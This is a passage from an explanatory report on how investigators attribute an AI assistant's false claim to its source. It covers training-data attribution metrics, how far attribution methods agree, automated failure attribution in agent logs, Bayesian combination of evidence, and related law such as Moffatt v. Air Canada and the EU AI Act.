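Chance differences between training runs lower the score. If they cause half of the variation between the retrained models, even a perfect method would have an ordinary correlation of only √0.5, or about 0.71. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) derives a correction for this noise. Averaging over many training runs also reduces it, but takes a lot of computation. *LoRIF* (2026) describes a test that left out each of 50 training examples in turn. For each of 50 random seeds, the researchers trained one full model and 50 reduced ones, which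 meant training GPT-2 small 2,550 times. Deng and colleagues point out that rounding and hardware differences also make retrained models an imperfect reference, though they found this error to be fairly small.

The LDS is also of little use for repeated errors. Suppose twenty training pages say that the Wexmoor footbridge opened in 1931, and any one of them would have been enough for the model to learn the claim. A random half of the training text leaves out all twenty only about once in a million draws, so comparing the retrained models would almost never reveal that the claim depends on these pages.

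Researchers know the source of a planted fact because they put it there. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) presents a benchmark that keeps the training procedure fixed and changes one property of the text at a time: how often it repeats a fact, how many distracting documents it contains, or how many facts there are. This can show when a method starts to fail, which a single overall score can't. But unlike a planted fact, the 1931 date might have several sources at once, such as old guidebooks, a hobbyist's blog and the model's guesses about bridges.

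A method can also score well on a test of planted facts without measuring any effect on the model. For models too large to retrain many times, *Bergson* offers a set of invented facts and checks whether a method retrieves the documents that state them. A keyword search could do well on that test.

Human labels are common for systems that work in many steps, where a person can read the log and say what went wrong. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 failed runs of systems in which several AI agents work together. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total naming the agent and the step responsible for each failure. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels and settled these by discussion.

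In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators with experience of such systems first worked independently. Their agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They then discussed the uncertain cases until everyone agreed, but more than one answer may still have been reasonable. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore treats disagreement as information about the failure and keeps the different views.

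People can also label only what they can see. An annotator who reads the blog and the assistant's answer will probably name the blog as the source of the date 1931, even if the model would have given the same date without the blog.

### How far attribution methods agree

If nobody knows the right answer, an investigator might hope that several methods will point to the same document. In November 2026, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, tested whether they do. They compared 12 methods from four families:

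- gradient methods, including an influence function
- methods that compare the model's internal states
- methods that use a separate model to compare the meaning of texts
- methods that count shared words, such as BM25

They fine-tuned seven models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on five datasets each. For each of the 35 resulting models, they compared the methods on 1,000 random documents.

One of their measures is how often one method's scores correctly predict which of two documents another method will score higher. Guessing is right half the time. Only methods from the same family consistently predicted each other with more than 75% accuracy. Across families, the only pairs above 65% combined a word-counting method with a meaning-based one. Even within the gradient family, one pair fell to 56% on a general set of instructions.

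When the researchers compared full rankings, gradient methods correlated negligibly with meaning-based ones. The influence function also correlated negligibly with the simpler gradient methods, although they could predict each other's choices between two documents. Both results are possible because the prediction test fits a separate weight for each question, and the weight can be negative, so two methods that ranked the documents in opposite orders would pass. An investigator who wants to know which document ranks first needs the rankings themselves to agree.

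The pattern was similar across models and datasets, so it probably isn't specific to one set-up. The researchers also reviewed 60 comparisons by hand and found that BM25 often matched documents because they shared a prompt template. Gradient and meaning-based methods more often grouped examples that called for a similar kind of response, such as a refusal.

The study doesn't show which methods are right, since it had no retrained models to check them against. It also covers fine-tuning, in which a model learns from a fairly small set of examples. Most of the 1,000 random documents probably had little to do with any one question. The methods might agree more about a guidebook that plainly states the date.

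Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick the method that supports their claim and ignore negative results from other methods. In the Wexmoor case, a developer that wanted to blame the guidebook could publish a keyword search that ranks it first, and the guidebook's publisher could answer with a gradient ranking that puts it 4,000th. Both rankings could be genuine. A verdict is more convincing if the investigator chose the methods before seeing any results and then reported all the results.

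### Finding the faulty step automatically

Many assistants now search several times before they answer, or pass work between agents, so a false date can enter at an early step and show up much later. Automatic failure attribution uses software to read the log and try to identify the step that caused the error.

Zhang and colleagues define a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would turn the failure into a success. If a run has several, they blame the earliest. In symbols, with Z = 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, a mistake by agent i at step t is decisive if

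Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run with step t corrected) = 0

This applies the removal question to a step instead of a document. Zhang and colleagues asked language models to find the decisive errors in Who&When, their collection of 184 logs. The best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%.

Newer models do much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested several of them in October 2026. In the same month, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, trained a small network to find the faulty step from the hidden states of an open model as it reads the log. They compared it with earlier methods, including one from *ASCon* (2026). The table shows how often each method named the exact step:

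| Method | Who&When, short logs (about 9 steps) | Who&When, long logs (about 29 steps) | Who&When Pro (planted errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always name the first step | 16% | 2% | 7% |
| Best result for each set in Zhang and colleagues' tests | 26% | 9% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, asked directly | 52% | 36% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8, asked directly | 46% | 39% | – |
| ASCon, as tested by Jin and colleagues | 26% | 22% | 83% |
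| ReCast | 45% | 33% | 91% |

The best current methods find the right step in about half of the short logs and two fifths of the long ones. The ranking of the top models means little, because the percentages reported by Zheng and colleagues imply that they used only 28 long logs. Opus 4.8 therefore beat GPT-5.6 Terra by a single log, and Opus 4.8's true accuracy on long logs could be anywhere from about 24% to 58%.

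The results in the last column look far better because researchers planted the errors in Who&When Pro and knew where they were. Jin and colleagues also trained ReCast and ASCon on other examples from the same benchmark. Training doesn't fully explain the difference, though, because GPT-5.6 Luna, which had no such training, found 64% of the planted errors when it read the logs step by step, compared with 32% and 19% on the two older sets. Random guesses were right 26% of the time on Who&When Pro, so its logs offer fewer steps to choose from. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the benchmark's single-agent runs because methods already find nearly all the errors in them. High accuracy on planted errors doesn't carry over to errors that arise by themselves.

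Some of the gap may also come from the older labels. *DoVer* (2025) rechecked labels in Who&When and found that uncertainty about the right answer was a major reason models seemed to be wrong. In some logs, the system had tried several strategies, and more than one step could reasonably be labeled as the cause of the failure. Planting errors doesn't entirely remove this problem, since *DeFA* (2026) notes that some failures in Who&When Pro have several acceptable answers.

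A judge can do well on easier measures and still often miss the step where the error occurred. Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82% of the long logs but the right step in only 36%. With the older model GPT-4o, the figures were 60% and 7%, and *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) concludes that such a judge often blames the right agent for the wrong reason. In *DeFA*, models that read a whole log at once named the exact step in 15% to 18% of cases and came within three steps of it in 61% to 73%. The higher figures are less impressive than they look, because a window of three steps either way can cover seven of the nine steps in a typical short log.

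Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, raise the more basic objection that the step marked as decisive can be a matter of convention. They studied agents that handle airline and retail customers, and replayed each failed run to find the action that had made success impossible. For one model, only 66 of 596 failures had such an action. In the other 530, the agent had given up, and the researchers marked the point where it stopped as the decisive step. Software can exploit this convention without reading anything. On three sets of these runs, always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time, better than any method they tested. On the failures that replay could confirm, the same rule did little better than chance.

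An assistant that gives a false date because it never looked for the right page has also failed by omission. There may be several steps at which another search would have prevented the error, but none that introduced it.

### Faults in repeated searches

The closest test to the Wexmoor case is in *When Failures Propagate* (Pothuru, Setty and Vidra, 2026). The researchers took questions that an assistant had answered correctly using up to three searches, damaged the results of one search, and let the assistant continue from there. The assistant could still recover from the error, and the researchers kept the runs that ended in a wrong answer. They then tested whether several methods could identify the damaged search.

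One method checks each set of search results for words from the correct answer and attributes the error to the first set that has too few. It was right 91% of the time when the damage was in the first search, but never when it was in the second or third. Early searches in a chain of questions rarely contain the final answer, so the method picked the first search in nearly every case.

A language model reading the log, and a test that repaired one search at a time, found damage to the second or third search in 25% to 48% of cases. In another experiment, the researchers changed a single fact in an otherwise relevant page, an error similar to a blog giving the wrong year. When the changed fact was in the second search, the language model was right in 49% of 51 cases and the repair test in 59%, a difference that could be due to chance.

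All of these methods had the correct answer to work from. Someone investigating a known error usually has it too, but software that monitors an assistant live doesn't. The failures at each search came from largely different questions, so the figures don't show how accuracy on the same question changes with depth.

Another limit of repairing a step is that an effective repair need not be at the earliest cause (*ReplayRCA*, 2026). If the assistant had opened the town council's page at its last step, it would have answered 1934, but the 1931 it gave may still have come from a badly worded query at the start.

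### Combining findings

Since single tests are unreliable, an investigator usually has to combine several. Bayes' rule does this by multiplying the starting probability of each origin by the probability of each finding if that origin were the true one, and then rescaling the results to add up to 100%:

P(origin | findings) ∝ P(origin) × P(finding 1 | origin) × P(finding 2 | origin, finding 1) × …

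All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that for a question like the one about the footbridge, retrieval causes half of an assistant's false dates, and pretraining and unsupported generation cause a quarter each. The investigator makes three findings, which would have these probabilities under each origin:

| Finding | If retrieval | If pretraining | If unsupported generation |
|---|---|---|---|
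| A retrieved passage says the bridge opened in 1931 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| A closed-book run also gives 1931 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Ten more closed-book runs give several different years | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

After the passage turns up, retrieval has a weight of 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.40, pretraining 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075, and unsupported generation 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125. These add up to 0.4875, so the probability of retrieval is 0.40/0.4875, or 82%. The other findings change it again:

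| Stage | Retrieval | Pretraining | Unsupported generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| After finding the passage | 82% | 15% | 3% |
| After one closed-book run | 24% | 72% | 4% |
| After ten more | 52% | 39% | 10% |

An investigator who had seen only the retrieved passage would blame the blog with some confidence, but would blame the training text if they stopped after a single closed-book run. With all three findings, retrieval is only slightly more likely than the alternatives, because the changing years suggest that the model had no settled date and that its first closed-book answer matched by chance.

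The starting probabilities also matter. Someone who began with 20% for retrieval, 60% for pretraining and 20% for unsupported generation would end up with 77% for pretraining on the same evidence. NewsGuard and its critics disagreed over the Pravda network partly because they began with different ideas of how often propaganda reaches an assistant. The other probabilities should come from tests on errors with known causes, but these tests are scarce.

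Now suppose the ten extra runs all give 1931. With the opposite probabilities for the third finding (0.20, 0.80 and 0.20), the calculation gives 91% for pretraining and 8% for retrieval. This looks like a firm verdict, but it leaves out the possibility that the claim is overdetermined. The investigator can add a fourth option, that the blog and the model's memory would each have produced 1931 alone:

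| Origin | Starting probability | Passage found | Closed-book run gives 1931 | Ten more runs agree | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval alone | 40% | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 2% |
| Pretraining alone | 20% | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 29% |
| Either one | 15% | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 68% |
| Unsupported generation | 25% | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1% |

The most likely verdict now includes both retrieval and pretraining as origins. More closed-book runs wouldn't change this, because they test only the model's memory. Editing the blog wouldn't show which source the model used when the blog matched its memory.

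### What the law has needed to know

A court may not need to know where a false claim came from. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia considered a case brought by Jake Moffatt, who had asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot said customers could apply for the discount after buying a ticket, but it linked to a page that said the airline did not give the discount after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it was not responsible for what its chatbot said.

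The tribunal held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot's answers, and found that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. Air Canada had given the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. The error could have come from an outdated page, a misreading of the right page or text generated without a source, and the ruling would have been the same. The origin would matter more if the airline wanted to fix the chatbot or recover the money from a supplier.

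The origin of a false claim could matter more in a defamation case. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025 over an AI Overview that falsely said the state's attorney general was suing the company. The pages Google linked to reportedly did not contain the claim. As of late 2025, no court had decided whether Google was liable.

If the linked pages don't connect Wolf River with a lawsuit, the system didn't copy the claim from them. It may have joined the company's name to a report about other solar firms. This could affect Google's defense, because US law generally protects websites from liability for information that somebody else provided, and that protection is harder to claim for an accusation that appears on no other page. But the model may have received more than the linked pages. Google's records could show whether another page made the accusation,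 so a party in such a case would want the company to preserve its logs.

The European Union's AI Act requires logging only for "high-risk" systems, such as those used to select job applicants or assess people's credit. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and the organizations that use the systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months. Most of these duties were originally due to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

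A general assistant that answers a question about a footbridge isn't normally a high-risk system, so these duties would not cover the Wexmoor log. Even for high-risk systems, the Act doesn't specifically require a copy of every retrieved passage. It sets out the minimum contents of a log only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. A company could therefore comply and still lack the record needed to replay an answer. Keeping logs for six months may also not be enough if nobody notices the false claim until later.

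### The evidence each verdict needs

This table gives the least evidence that would justify each verdict about the 1931 date, and a finding that would overturn it.

| Verdict | Least evidence | Finding that would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant copied the date from a retrieved page | The log contains a passage that states it, and the date disappears when the investigator removes every copy | The date is just as common without the copies |
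| The assistant misread a correct page | The page gives 1931 for something else, and changing that year changes the answer | The answer stays at 1931 after the change |
| The date came from pretraining | Closed-book runs keep giving 1931 under neutral instructions, the model doesn't give that year for invented bridges, and text from before the training cutoff states it | Nothing in the training text states the date, or 1931 turns out to be the model's usual guess |
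| One particular training document caused it | Models retrained without that document make the claim much less often, averaged over several runs | The retrained models make the claim just as often |
| No source supports the date | Neither a complete log nor a thorough search of the training text contains it, and closed-book answers vary | A passage the model received or trained on connects the bridge's opening with 1931 |
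| Retrieval and pretraining would each have been enough | The model gives 1931 without documents, and also follows the page when the investigator changes its date | The date disappears in closed-book runs, or the model ignores the changed page |
| Hidden instructions or a server fault caused it | With everything else the same, the date disappears under the earlier instructions or on a working server | The date is just as common after the change |
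| The origin is unknown | The original context is lost, and new runs don't reproduce the claim | Someone finds the log, or a saved copy of the context reproduces the claim |
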